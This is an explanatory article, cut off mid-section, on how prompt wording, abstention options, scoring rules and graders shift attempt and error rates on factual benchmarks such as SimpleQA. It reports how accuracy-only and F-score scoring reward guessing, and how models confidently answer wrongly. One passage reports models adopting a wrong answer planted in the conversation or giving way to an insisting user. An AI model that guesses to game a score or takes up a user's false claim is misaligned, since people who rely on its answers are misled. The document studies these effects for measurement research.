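# How Prompts, Abstention Instructions, Scoring Rules and Graders Change Measured Attempt Rates

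## What an attempt rate measures

Short-answer factual testing measures how much a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, can recall about the world. The tester asks the model a question with a single right answer, such as who received a particular award in 2010, and compares the reply with a reference answer. The reply can be right, wrong, or an abstention, which is a reply that contains no answer, such as "I don't know". The attempt rate is the share of all questions that the model answers, whether rightly or wrongly.

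The attempt rate matters to people who rely on these systems because a wrong answer can mislead them, while after an abstention they at least know to look elsewhere. Rates are hard to compare because they depend on what the model knows, what the prompt (the text the model receives) says about guessing, and how a grader labels the replies. The same model can therefore have very different rates on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with their own procedures) without a mistake in either.

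### SimpleQA and its three grades

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, is the model case. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid annotators wrote its 4,326 questions. Each question had to have one indisputable answer, so a writer had to ask "which city" instead of "where". The answer had to stay the same over time, be available by the end of 2023, and be supported by a web page. To make sure the questions were hard, the writer looked at four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team dropped every question on which the two disagreed.

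SimpleQA's difficulty filter favors questions that 2024 models failed, so a model's error rate on SimpleQA is a poor guide to how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use.

As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the reference answer 94.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) attributes half of the mismatches to mistakes by the annotator or the grading program. The other half came from problems with the questions, such as ambiguous wording or reputable websites that contradict each other, which implies that about 3% of the questions are faulty. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) introduces a 1,000-question successor that corrects wrong labels, removes near-duplicates and balances the topics.

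Every reply receives one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate them with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst):

- **Correct**: the reply contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it.
- **Incorrect**: the reply contradicts the reference answer somewhere, even if it does so with a hedge. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect.
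- **Not attempted**: the reply does not give the full reference answer and contradicts nothing in it. "I don't know" belongs here, and so does advice to look the match up online.

The grader is a version of ChatGPT that receives the reply, the reference answer and a page of instructions, so "not attempted" is a judgement about the content of a reply. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with two of the grades. Requests for clarification count as "not attempted", as do admissions of ignorance, but hedged replies are harder to classify.

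### The measures

For a test of N questions, let C be the number of correct replies, W the number of wrong ones and A the number of abstentions, so C + W + A = N. The usual measures are all calculated from these counts.

- Attempt rate = (C + W) / N
- Accuracy = C / N
- Error rate = W / N
- Accuracy given attempts = C / (C + W)
- Net score = (C − W) / N
- F-score = 2C / (2C + 2W + A)

Papers use different names for these measures. Attempt rate often appears as "coverage". Wei and colleagues' "correct given attempted" is called "conditional accuracy" in *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) and "answered accuracy" in Şenol's *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026). Şenol also notes that the error rate equals the attempt rate multiplied by one minus accuracy given attempts, which helps in reading any published table. An error rate can therefore fall because the model answers fewer questions or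 because its answers become more accurate, and often for both reasons.

In his own experiment, for example, Şenol asked eleven models 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In one condition, each model had to answer. In the other, it first listed the information the question required, rated its confidence in each item, and answered only if the average reached 0.90. The error rate fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. The attempt rate fell from 100% to 87.6%, which would have lowered the error rate to about 11.5% if accuracy on attempted questions had stayed the same. The rest of the reduction came from higher accuracy on the questions the models still answered, which rose from 86.9% to 89.7%.

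SimpleQA combines accuracy and accuracy given attempts into one number, the F-score. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. The metric is still in use, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continued training of frontier models, lists it for SimpleQA Verified. The F-score can reward guessing, a weakness that Wei and colleagues credit the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai with pointing out. As a single fraction, it is twice the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts. If a model has a chance q of getting one more question right, abstaining adds 1 to the denominator, while answering adds 2 to the denominator and, on average, 2q to the numerator. The two options break even when q is about half the model's F-score so far. Wei and colleagues show that a guess with a better than even chance always raises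 the expected score, and a model with an F-score of 30% gains from any guess with a chance above roughly 15%.

In their results table, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, attempted about a quarter of the questions, getting 5.1% of all questions right and 19.6% wrong. GPT-4o mini attempted 99%, with 8.6% right and 90.5% wrong. The two models' F-scores were almost the same, at 8.2 and 8.6, although GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

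Their net scores are far apart, at −14.5 and −81.9. Net score is the simplest of a family of scores that Wei and colleagues propose as an alternative, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses p points. Net score is the average when p = 1. A model that declines every question scores zero, and all eight models in the 2024 table fell below that baseline. Wei and colleagues admit that the choice of p is somewhat arbitrary, and it determines how confident a model must be before answering has a higher expected score than abstaining.

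Net score can also hide a change in behaviour. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, but its net score was only slightly lower.

### A worked example

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA without web access. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other measures can be calculated from these figures.

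| Measure | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 48% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% |
| Accuracy given attempts | 46% | 24% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |
| F-score | 30% | 24% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini has slightly lower accuracy than o4-mini but does better on every measure that accounts for wrong answers, most of them by a wide margin. OpenAI's interpretation is that strategic guessing raises both accuracy and errors.

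The two-point lead in accuracy is weak evidence that o4-mini has more knowledge than GPT-5-thinking-mini. o4-mini answered nearly everything, so 24% is close to the most it could have scored. GPT-5-thinking-mini left 52 questions in every hundred blank. If it had guessed on those and got just over two right, or about 4%, it would have overtaken o4-mini. Accuracy is a lower bound on the share of questions a model could answer correctly if it had to attempt them all, and the bound is loose when the attempt rate is low.

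The last digits are also uncertain. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which OpenAI published within weeks of these figures, reports that o4-mini answered 23.4% of questions correctly and 75.0% incorrectly, which leaves 1.6% unattempted.

A low error rate can mislead in the other direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that the two-model comparison comes from, also covers the smallest model in the series, gpt-5-thinking-nano, and the largest, gpt-5-thinking. The small model answered 31% of all questions wrong and the large one 40%, but the small model answered only 11% correctly, compared with 55% for the large one. The small model's accuracy given attempts was therefore about 26%, less than half the large model's 58%.

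### What "hallucination rate" divides by

Researchers call a confident false statement a hallucination, and many reports give a hallucination rate instead of an error rate. Reports use different denominators for this rate, often without a warning to the reader.

OpenAI's two documents divide wrong answers by all questions, so their hallucination rate is the error rate as defined above. Şenol does the same, and separately reports the share of attempted questions answered wrongly, which the statistical literature calls selective risk. A third version divides wrong answers by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health-care agents, gives an explicit formula for this version. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to give the right one.

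With these three denominators, the rates are 26%, 54% and 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 75%, 76% and 99% for o4-mini. GPT-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, looks almost three times as reliable with the first denominator but only modestly better with the second.

When a report does not state its denominator, arithmetic can sometimes recover it. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of knowledge across many fields, GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) and Grok 4 both have an accuracy of 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. These rates would fit a denominator of questions not answered correctly, in which case GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Grok 4 on about 39%. The denominator cannot be all questions, because each model's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to more than 100%. It cannot be attempted questions either, because accuracy among attempts is at least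 the overall 39%, so at most 61% of attempts can be wrong.

The difference matters when someone compares two reports. The GPT-5 System Card reports a 40% hallucination rate for gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA, about half of the 81%. The SimpleQA rate becomes 89% with the third denominator, which is higher than the 81%.

The same system card also uses "hallucination rate" to mean the share of factual claims in long replies that contain an error. This rate has no fixed relation to the rates above because it is measured per claim, and one reply may contain dozens of claims.

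### Knowledge and willingness to answer

An attempt rate reflects both a model's knowledge and its willingness to answer. Knowledge means the chance, for each question, that the model's best answer would be right. Willingness to answer depends on how high the model's estimate of that chance must be before it answers instead of abstaining.

A hypothetical model shows the separation. Suppose it answers 100 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each of 20, a 50% chance on each of 30, and a 10% chance on each of the other 50. If it can tell these groups apart, its expected results depend on which groups it attempts.

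| Answers if the chance is at least | Attempt rate | Accuracy | Error rate | Accuracy given attempts | Net score | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 38% | 62% | 38% | −24 | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 17% | 66% | +16 | 44% |
| 90% | 20% | 18% | 2% | 90% | +16 | 30% |

The knowledge is the same in all three rows, but accuracy is best in the first, the F-score in the second and accuracy given attempts in the third. The second and third rows tie on net score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, conclude more generally that unless a test states how sure a model should be before it answers, no single model is best except one that is always right. They also show that abstaining is never the best reply when a test counts only right answers, as nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed did.

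Real models do not estimate their chances of being right so accurately. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer, the models consistently overstated it. An overconfident model attempts more questions than a well-calibrated one when both require the same confidence to answer.

The setup of a test, meaning everything besides the model and the questions, can change how willing a model is to answer without changing what it knows. Moon (2026) shows this most clearly in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, which tested twelve checkpoints (saved versions) of small open models on one set of questions. Two of the prompts stated the same rule, to abstain if the chance of being right was below 75%, and differed in a single line. That line limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain", and it raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The models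 were the same under both prompts, so what they know cannot explain a shift of that size. Willingness and knowledge are not perfectly separated, though, because changing the prompt can also change the answer a model gives, and Moon found that some of his comparisons depended on how he treated such cases.

The most direct way to measure knowledge alone is to require an answer to every question. When told never to abstain, Moon's models answered 35% to 61% of the questions correctly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also pairs a test that allows abstention with one that forces a reply. Its training method penalises unsupported statements, and the trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame. The model's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its accuracy over all questions fell slightly. Most of the gain therefore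 came from declining questions it would have got wrong.

Without a forced-answer run, it is easy to confuse a model that doesn't know the answers with one that decides badly when to answer. Moon scored his twelve checkpoints under a rule that deducts three times as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. All twelve scored below the always-abstain baseline, though some had abstained on at least half of the questions and others on about one in twenty. Moon points out that a negative score alone cannot show which of the two problems a model has.

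Equal accuracy at unequal attempt rates does not establish equal knowledge. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what models can say about people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description for 38.80% of the entities, which the paper takes as a sign of equal breadth of knowledge. But Llama abstained far more often, so its hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%. Llama declined close to a third of the items, and it might have got some of them right.

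High accuracy on attempted questions also needs careful interpretation. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) is a multiple-choice benchmark in Arctic science that leaves the right option out of some questions. ChatGPT Astra had the best accuracy on the questions it answered, but it abstained on 63% of the questions that included the right option.

Anyone who measures attempt rates, or judges published ones, has to consider several choices in the setup. The first is the default prompt, since even a bare question is a choice of wording. The tester then decides whether to add a line telling the model it may say it does not know, and whether to tell it how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored. Once the replies are in, someone chooses a grader and its rules. When two models or two benchmarks are compared, a difference in any of these choices can be mistaken for a difference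 in knowledge.

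## Choosing the default prompt

A tester who adds no instructions still sends the model a prompt, and the organisations that run factual benchmarks send different ones. Some send little more than the question, while others add a sentence that allows, encourages or discourages abstention.

### What the benchmarks send to the model

The reference code for SimpleQA is in *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public library of tests. For chat models such as GPT-4o, the library adds a system message, which is text that comes before the user's words and applies to the whole conversation. It adds none for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which did not support system messages. The library also lists scores for models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, with the prompt marked "unknown".

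Others run the same questions with different prompts. EvalScope's *SimpleQA*, from an open-source testing toolkit, puts a short instruction before each question. Haas and colleagues print the full grader prompt for SimpleQA Verified but describe the model's side of the test only as standard settings without tools. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that runs SimpleQA Verified, has added a short text after each question since 27 August 2026.

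*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) studies whether search agents, which are models that look through documents before they answer, can recover from an earlier mistake. It uses BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents.

| Benchmark and source of the prompt | Text that accompanies the question | Abstention |
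|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, OpenAI | "You are a helpful assistant." (nothing for o-series models) | Not mentioned |
| SimpleQA, EvalScope | "Answer the question:" | Not mentioned |
| SimpleQA with confidence ratings, OpenAI | "Please give your best guess", with a confidence percentage | Not mentioned, but the request is for a guess |
| SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues | None specified | Not mentioned |
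| SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI | "This is a guessing game, not a test." Then: no penalty for a wrong answer, an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know", and "Give your single best guess." | Discouraged |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Pagadala and colleagues | "Give a concise answer, or state that you cannot determine it." | Allowed |
| *AA-Omniscience* | "answer with JUST the answer (no explanation)". On not knowing, or needing more context or tools: "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer" | Preferred |

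*AA-Omniscience* describes its prompt as an instruction to answer only when confident, but the prompt does not mention confidence. Each model has to decide what counts as not knowing, and a model that is 40% sure of an answer could reasonably give it or abstain.

Epoch's text says that wrong answers carry no penalty. This is true of plain accuracy, the measure Epoch reports. It would be false in a benchmark that ranks models by net score, and a model that acted on it there would lose points.

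### What a bare question leaves open

When the prompt contains only a question, the model's willingness to answer depends largely on how its developer trained it to behave when unsure. Haas and colleagues ran thirteen models on SimpleQA Verified. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 each attempted 99.3% of the questions and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 35.5% and 33.9%. OpenAI's models also differed widely from one another, with GPT-5 attempting 94.6% and GPT-5 Mini 40.4%.

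Differences in knowledge alone cannot explain this spread. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano both answered 10.2% of the questions correctly, but Flash Lite attempted 84.0% and Nano 42.2%. Flash Lite therefore answered about 74% of the questions incorrectly, and Nano 32%.

A model's default attempt rate can be quite stable when the settings match. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the version in the UK government's public collection of tests, reports that a September 2025 rerun of GPT-5 Nano again had an attempt rate of 42.2%, with accuracy of 10.8%. For this run, the maintainers set the limit on reply length to the maximum OpenAI allows. Accuracy fell with the collection's default limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), presumably because a reasoning model uses some of them before it starts its answer.

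Epoch's change of prompt is the best evidence of how much a model's default attempt rate reflects its willingness to answer. Epoch and Generality Labs tested 12 models on all 1,000 questions, asking each question alone and with each of nine candidate instructions. Without an instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Across the models that Epoch re-evaluated with the new prompt, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

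#### The provider's own system prompt

The tester does not always see the whole prompt, because the provider may add its own text to a question sent through an API. Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and received it, 15 August 2025. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, GPT-5 gave the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the provider's text.

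A date that a provider adds to the prompt should hardly affect an attempt rate, but a hidden line about uncertainty or brevity could. The provider could also change that line between two runs of the same benchmark, so two testers who both report a bare question may have used different prompts without knowing it.

#### Reasoning effort

The first SimpleQA results (Wei et al., 2024) suggested that reasoning makes models more cautious. The reasoning model o1-mini left 28.5% of the questions unattempted, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o mini. The larger o1-preview left 9.2% unattempted, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models may use their reasoning to recognise when they do not know an answer.

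Later models do not fit this explanation well. In tests by Haas and colleagues, o3 and o4-mini, which are also reasoning models, attempted 99.3% and 96.5% of the questions. Reasoning may help a model recognize when it doesn't know an answer, but whether it then abstains seems to depend on how the developer trained it. Comparing o1-mini with GPT-4o mini cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of training, because the models differ in more than reasoning.

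A cleaner comparison changes the effort setting within one model. OpenAI lists SimpleQA accuracy at several settings.

| Model | Low effort | Default effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.4% | 49.4% | 48.6% |
| o4-mini | 20.2% | 20.2% | 19.3% |
| o3-mini | 13.0% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

All of the differences are below one point. With 4,326 questions, a score near 49% has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so the table gives no evidence that effort affects accuracy on this kind of question. Effort could still affect abstention, because a model that abstained instead of answering wrongly on some questions would have the same accuracy.

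Something else in the setup mattered more than effort did. OpenAI later reported 23.4% accuracy for o4-mini in its gpt-oss model card, more than three points above the default figure here, although both figures are for SimpleQA without web access.

#### Access to search

Haas and colleagues report that models score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when tools are switched on, so they recommend the benchmark only for measuring what a model can recall. With tools off, some models decline to answer on the grounds that they cannot look the answer up. The grader's prompt lists "Without researching the web, I cannot answer this question" as one example of a reply that counts as not attempted.

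An agent that can search may also give no answer for reasons that have little to do with doubt. Pagadala and colleagues allowed their agents up to 20 rounds of searching and opening pages, then asked for a final answer. In 51 runs with Nemotron, a small open model from Nvidia, they put the decisive passage in the prompt at the start. In 19 of those runs, Nemotron searched until it reached the limit and then returned no text. These runs failed to finish, so counting them as abstentions would overstate Nemotron's caution.

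Retrieved documents can also change how willing a model is to answer. Pagadala and colleagues took questions that each of four models had answered wrongly without documents, and asked them again with passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer. Google's Gemma 4 abstained on 383 of its 542 questions, or about 70%. It would probably have abstained on some of these in any second run, because the selection excluded questions on which it had abstained the first time. Nemotron, given the same kind of passages, abstained in under 1% of its replies.

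Gemma was right to decline, since the passages did not contain the answer and its first replies had been wrong. But a tester who leaves search results in the prompt when trying to measure recall will get a very different attempt rate than the question alone would produce.

### Instructions that do not mention abstention

Many prompts include instructions about length, format or effort that don't mention guessing. In factual testing, the most common is to keep the reply short, because short replies are easier to grade. This instruction may discourage abstention, since a model that must give only the answer has little room to explain its doubts.

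Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted only 18% of the questions when Epoch sent them bare. In *AA-Omniscience*, all 36 models, including Haiku 4.5, attempted at least 42% of the questions, even though the prompt states a preference for abstention over error. That prompt also asks for "JUST the answer", which may have contributed to Haiku 4.5's higher attempt rate, but the different questions or graders could also explain it. Asking for brevity has no fixed effect, since the line that steeply raised abstention in Moon's tests also limited the reply.

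General encouragement to be careful appears to have little effect on abstention. In a small side study, Pagadala and colleagues added a paragraph to their standard prompt urging the model to think carefully and avoid careless mistakes. With each version of the prompt, each model gave 72 replies across nine questions. Abstentions went from 2 to 3 for Nemotron and from 30 to 28 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. For the smaller Qwen3-4B they rose from 21 to 30, but replies that the scoring program could not read fell from 12 to 1, so part of that rise may reflect better formatting.

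Another version asked the model to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Nemotron's abstentions rose to 13, while Qwen3-4B's fell to 13 despite the explicit permission to abstain. With nine questions, these results are weak evidence of how large the effects are.

#### "Always answer" system prompts

A company that builds a product on a language model can use the system prompt to tell the model to answer every question. On ordinary factual questions, this should have a similar effect to Epoch's text, which turned nearly all abstentions into guesses. Error rates will then rise, because a model that declines a question usually has some reason to doubt its answer.

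An instruction to always answer distorts results more on questions that have no right answer, such as the items in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* from which the right option is missing. Abstention is the only correct reply to these, so a model that obeys the instruction must fail. The low score therefore measures obedience, and the tester needs a second run without the instruction to find out whether the model can recognise an unanswerable question. A tester can also introduce the problem by accident, for instance by reusing a multiple-choice template that allows only a letter as the reply.

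#### Earlier turns in the conversation

Most factual benchmarks ask each question in a new conversation. In ordinary use, a question may follow an earlier answer or a user's claim, and Pagadala and colleagues measured how this affects abstention. They took the wrong answer each model had given without documents and put it back into the conversation. In one version, it followed the words "The answer is" in an earlier assistant reply. In another, the user was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it.

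The changes below are in percentage points, relative to a conversation without the wrong answer. In every case the model also had passages that were on topic but lacked the answer.

| Model | Confident earlier assistant reply | Insisting user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | −31.9 | −1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 | +41.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | −6.7 | +21.1 |
| Nemotron | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain either Gemma's fall (95% interval −36.5 to −27.2) or the rise for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI (+36.0 to +46.3). Nemotron hardly changed because it already almost never abstained.

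Of the 383 questions on which Gemma had abstained, it still abstained on 190 after the confident assistant reply, adopted the planted wrong answer on 160 and gave a different wrong answer on 31. The higher attempt rate therefore came with a higher error rate and no gain in correct answers, as expected when the passages do not contain the answer.

A user who insists on a wrong claim can also reduce the number of correct answers. When the passages did contain the answer, gpt-oss answered 94.9% of questions correctly without the wrong claim and 82.4% when the user insisted on it. Its abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8.3%, and it adopted the user's claim in 4.7% of its replies.

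Pagadala and colleagues warn that the two versions differ in both speaker and wording, so the results cannot show that users and assistants have different effects. The user's message also includes a request for confirmation. A model that cannot confirm the claim may reply that it cannot determine the answer, which the scoring rule counts as an abstention. The rise for gpt-oss may therefore reflect the request as much as the pressure. The team also added the abstention analysis after seeing its main results, and used one reply per question in each condition.

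In separate runs with search, the team had either the assistant or the user say the same hedged sentence. On average, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron adopted the wrong answer equally often in both cases, though the interval of −6 to +6 points allows for a modest effect. This comparison covered only adoption of the wrong answer, so the speaker's effect on abstention is still unknown.

A tester should start a new conversation for every question. If a program sends several questions in one conversation, or repeats a question after a wrong reply, the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt, so the prompt differs from model to model.

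### A bare prompt or an explicit one

The case for a bare prompt is that people rarely attach instructions about guessing to a factual question. OpenAI avoids role-play and worked examples in its library for a similar reason, believing that simple instructions better reflect how models perform in realistic use. A bare prompt also shows how a model behaves when nobody has told it what to do if it is unsure. Someone choosing a model for an assistant would want to know that Claude Haiku 4.5 declines four in five hard factual questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost none, a difference that largely disappears when the prompt asks every model to guess.

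However, a bare API call only partly resembles ordinary use, because most people reach a model through an app that adds its own system prompt and often web search.

The argument for an explicit prompt is that models may interpret a bare question differently. One developer may have trained its model to treat the question as a quiz with no penalty for guessing, and another to treat it as a request from someone who will rely on the answer. Accuracy then depends on the developer's choice as well as on the model's knowledge, because a model can't score higher than the share of questions it attempts, however much it knows. On Epoch's bare question, that limit was 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

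This mattered because Epoch calculates its Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, from the scores, and a model's caution would have counted as ignorance there. Epoch retired all the scores it had measured without the new text. This avoids mixing two kinds of result in one ranking, but it also removes the record of how each model behaves by default.

With an explicit prompt, the results depend partly on the wording. Epoch settled on its text after trials with 12 models, and a model with different training may respond differently to the same words. An instruction to prefer abstention also requires more of a model than a request to guess, because the model must judge whether it knows the answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, every model had the same instruction, yet the lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest 65%. Such a prompt gives every model the same stated task, but attempt rates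 still depend on what a model knows, how well it judges what it knows and how closely it follows the instruction.

The default prompt should depend on what the tester wants to measure. A prompt that asks models to guess is better for comparing knowledge, because caution can hardly affect accuracy when models decline under 1% of the questions. The bare question is better for comparing how models behave when a user simply asks, and the result should include the attempt rate, since accuracy alone would penalise cautious models. A tester who needs both can run the questions twice, and the second run costs little for a benchmark of 1,000 short questions.

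## Allowing the model to say it does not know

A tester who wants models to decline questions they cannot answer can give them that option in the prompt without attaching a score to it. The wording of the option can change the attempt rate by 50 percentage points or more for the same model and questions.

### Three ways to offer abstention

A permission line allows or asks the model to say that it does not know. Moon's version is "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'." This wording does not restrict the length or form of the reply, so the model can still hedge or explain.

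A reply-format line limits the reply to an answer or a fixed phrase. Moon's version, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'," doesn't specify when to abstain, so the model must decide.

A multiple-choice question can include abstention as one of its options. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" to questions that otherwise offered only "True" and "False". The model picks this option the same way it picks an answer, and on most tests any listed option might be the right one.

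Some prompts, including the one in AA-Omniscience, combine permission to abstain with a limit on the reply, so their results cannot show which part changes the attempt rate.

### The effect of one line on short-answer questions

Moon studied whether a rise in abstention means that a model is following a stated scoring rule, so he also needed to know how much models abstain when the prompt has no rule.

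His twelve checkpoints come from four open recipes: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. He took three from each recipe: one after training on example replies, one after further training on preferences between replies, and the released model. He used eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, as a looser check.

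Every model received the same questions, half from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The full set has 1,000 questions, and the comparisons of wording use 500 of them. Moon used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This removes most of the chance variation between runs, so a difference in results between two prompts comes almost entirely from the prompts.

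With the question alone, the twelve checkpoints abstained on 4% of questions on average. The reply-format line raised this to 54%, and the permission line raised it to 55%. Neither prompt contained a scoring rule or a threshold, so a single sentence was enough to lower the average attempt rate from 96% to about 45%.

The averages do not show the large differences between models. The table gives abstention rates for the released version of each model, with no scoring rule in the prompt.

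| Model | Question alone | With the reply-format line |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 81% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 58% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5% | 48% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 30% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 18% |

OLMo 2 32B and Phi-4 abstained at similar rates when given only the question, but adding a line that allowed "I don't know" raised the abstention rate by 84 points for OLMo 2 32B and 12 points for Phi-4. Size does not explain the difference, since the effect on OLMo 2 7B was almost as large as on the 32B model. According to Moon, I-CALM, another 2026 study, also found that an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B's attempt rate collapse.

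The reply-format line both restricts the form of the reply and names a way to decline. Moon's design cannot fully separate these two effects, but two of his other prompts suggest that naming a way to decline matters more. The permission line, which does not restrict the reply, raised abstention about as much as the reply-format line did. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to a prompt that stated a 75% threshold lowered average abstention from 20% to 9%.

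His other wordings of the 75% threshold fit this explanation. Average abstention was 24%, 35% and 91% under three prompts that included exact words for declining ("I abstain" or "I don't know"), and 9%, 10% and 20% under three that instructed the model to abstain without supplying the words. The prompts also differ in other ways, so this pattern is worth testing but does not establish a cause. With the reply-format line present, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed average abstention by less than one percentage point.

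### Adding "Unknown" to the choices

Ling and colleagues tested the added option on three commercial models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. They used 500 questions from each of two logic datasets. FLD contains artificial chains of deduction, and FOLIO contains similar problems in ordinary English. In both, the model reads some premises and decides whether a conclusion is true or false. Every question in the main test had a definite answer.

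The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Abstention with "Unknown" | Accuracy given attempts with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| DeepSeek, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
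| Gemini, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| Gemini, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

Averaged over the six rows, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and abstention reached 34.5%. Accuracy on attempted questions rose in every row, partly because forced guesses on true/false questions are right half the time, which moves the first column's success rate among uncertain answers towards 50%.

The same option had little effect on ordinary four-choice questions. Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth choice to 500 questions from each of four datasets, covering school science, medicine, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, and no model chose "Unknown" more than 7.4% of the time on any dataset.

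They then looked for the cause on the true/false questions. Relabelling the choices as A, B and C changed abstention by at most 6.3 points, and moving "Unknown" to a different position changed it by at most 4.1. Synonyms such as "Indeterminate" worked equally well. When they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", abstention stayed within 6.2 points of its earlier level, because the models used the new word to express doubt. One wrote, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty."

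Ling and colleagues conclude that adding an extra option triggers abstention and that the option's meaning matters little. They call this effect abstention inflation. The experiment supports a narrower version of this claim, because an extra option had almost no effect on the four-choice questions.

The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. FLD and FOLIO also contain problems whose correct label is "Unknown", because the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. "Unknown" is therefore a claim about the premises, and a model that picks it for a true conclusion may have missed a step in the proof rather than admitted that it does not know. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the models cited the question rather than their own ability in 94.6% to 100% of cases. Ling and colleagues interpret this as a failure of self-knowledge, but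 a model that had wrongly concluded that the premises were insufficient would give the same reply.

Factual recall is different because a question such as who won an award in 2010 has an answer whether or not the model knows it. The four-choice results are therefore the better guide for factual tests, and they show the opposite weakness, too little abstention. GPT-5.4-nano answered 50.6% of the logical reasoning questions correctly without an option to abstain, but when given that option, it abstained on only 5.6%.

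### Telling the model when to abstain

An instruction can also specify when the model should abstain. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, compared the effect of this condition with the effect of the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. They removed the right option from each of 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned 4 points, "ABSTAIN" earned none and a wrong answer lost points, so abstaining was always the best reply.

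They varied the penalty between 0.5, 1 and 2 points while keeping the instruction fixed. They then fixed the penalty at 1 point and compared three instructions:

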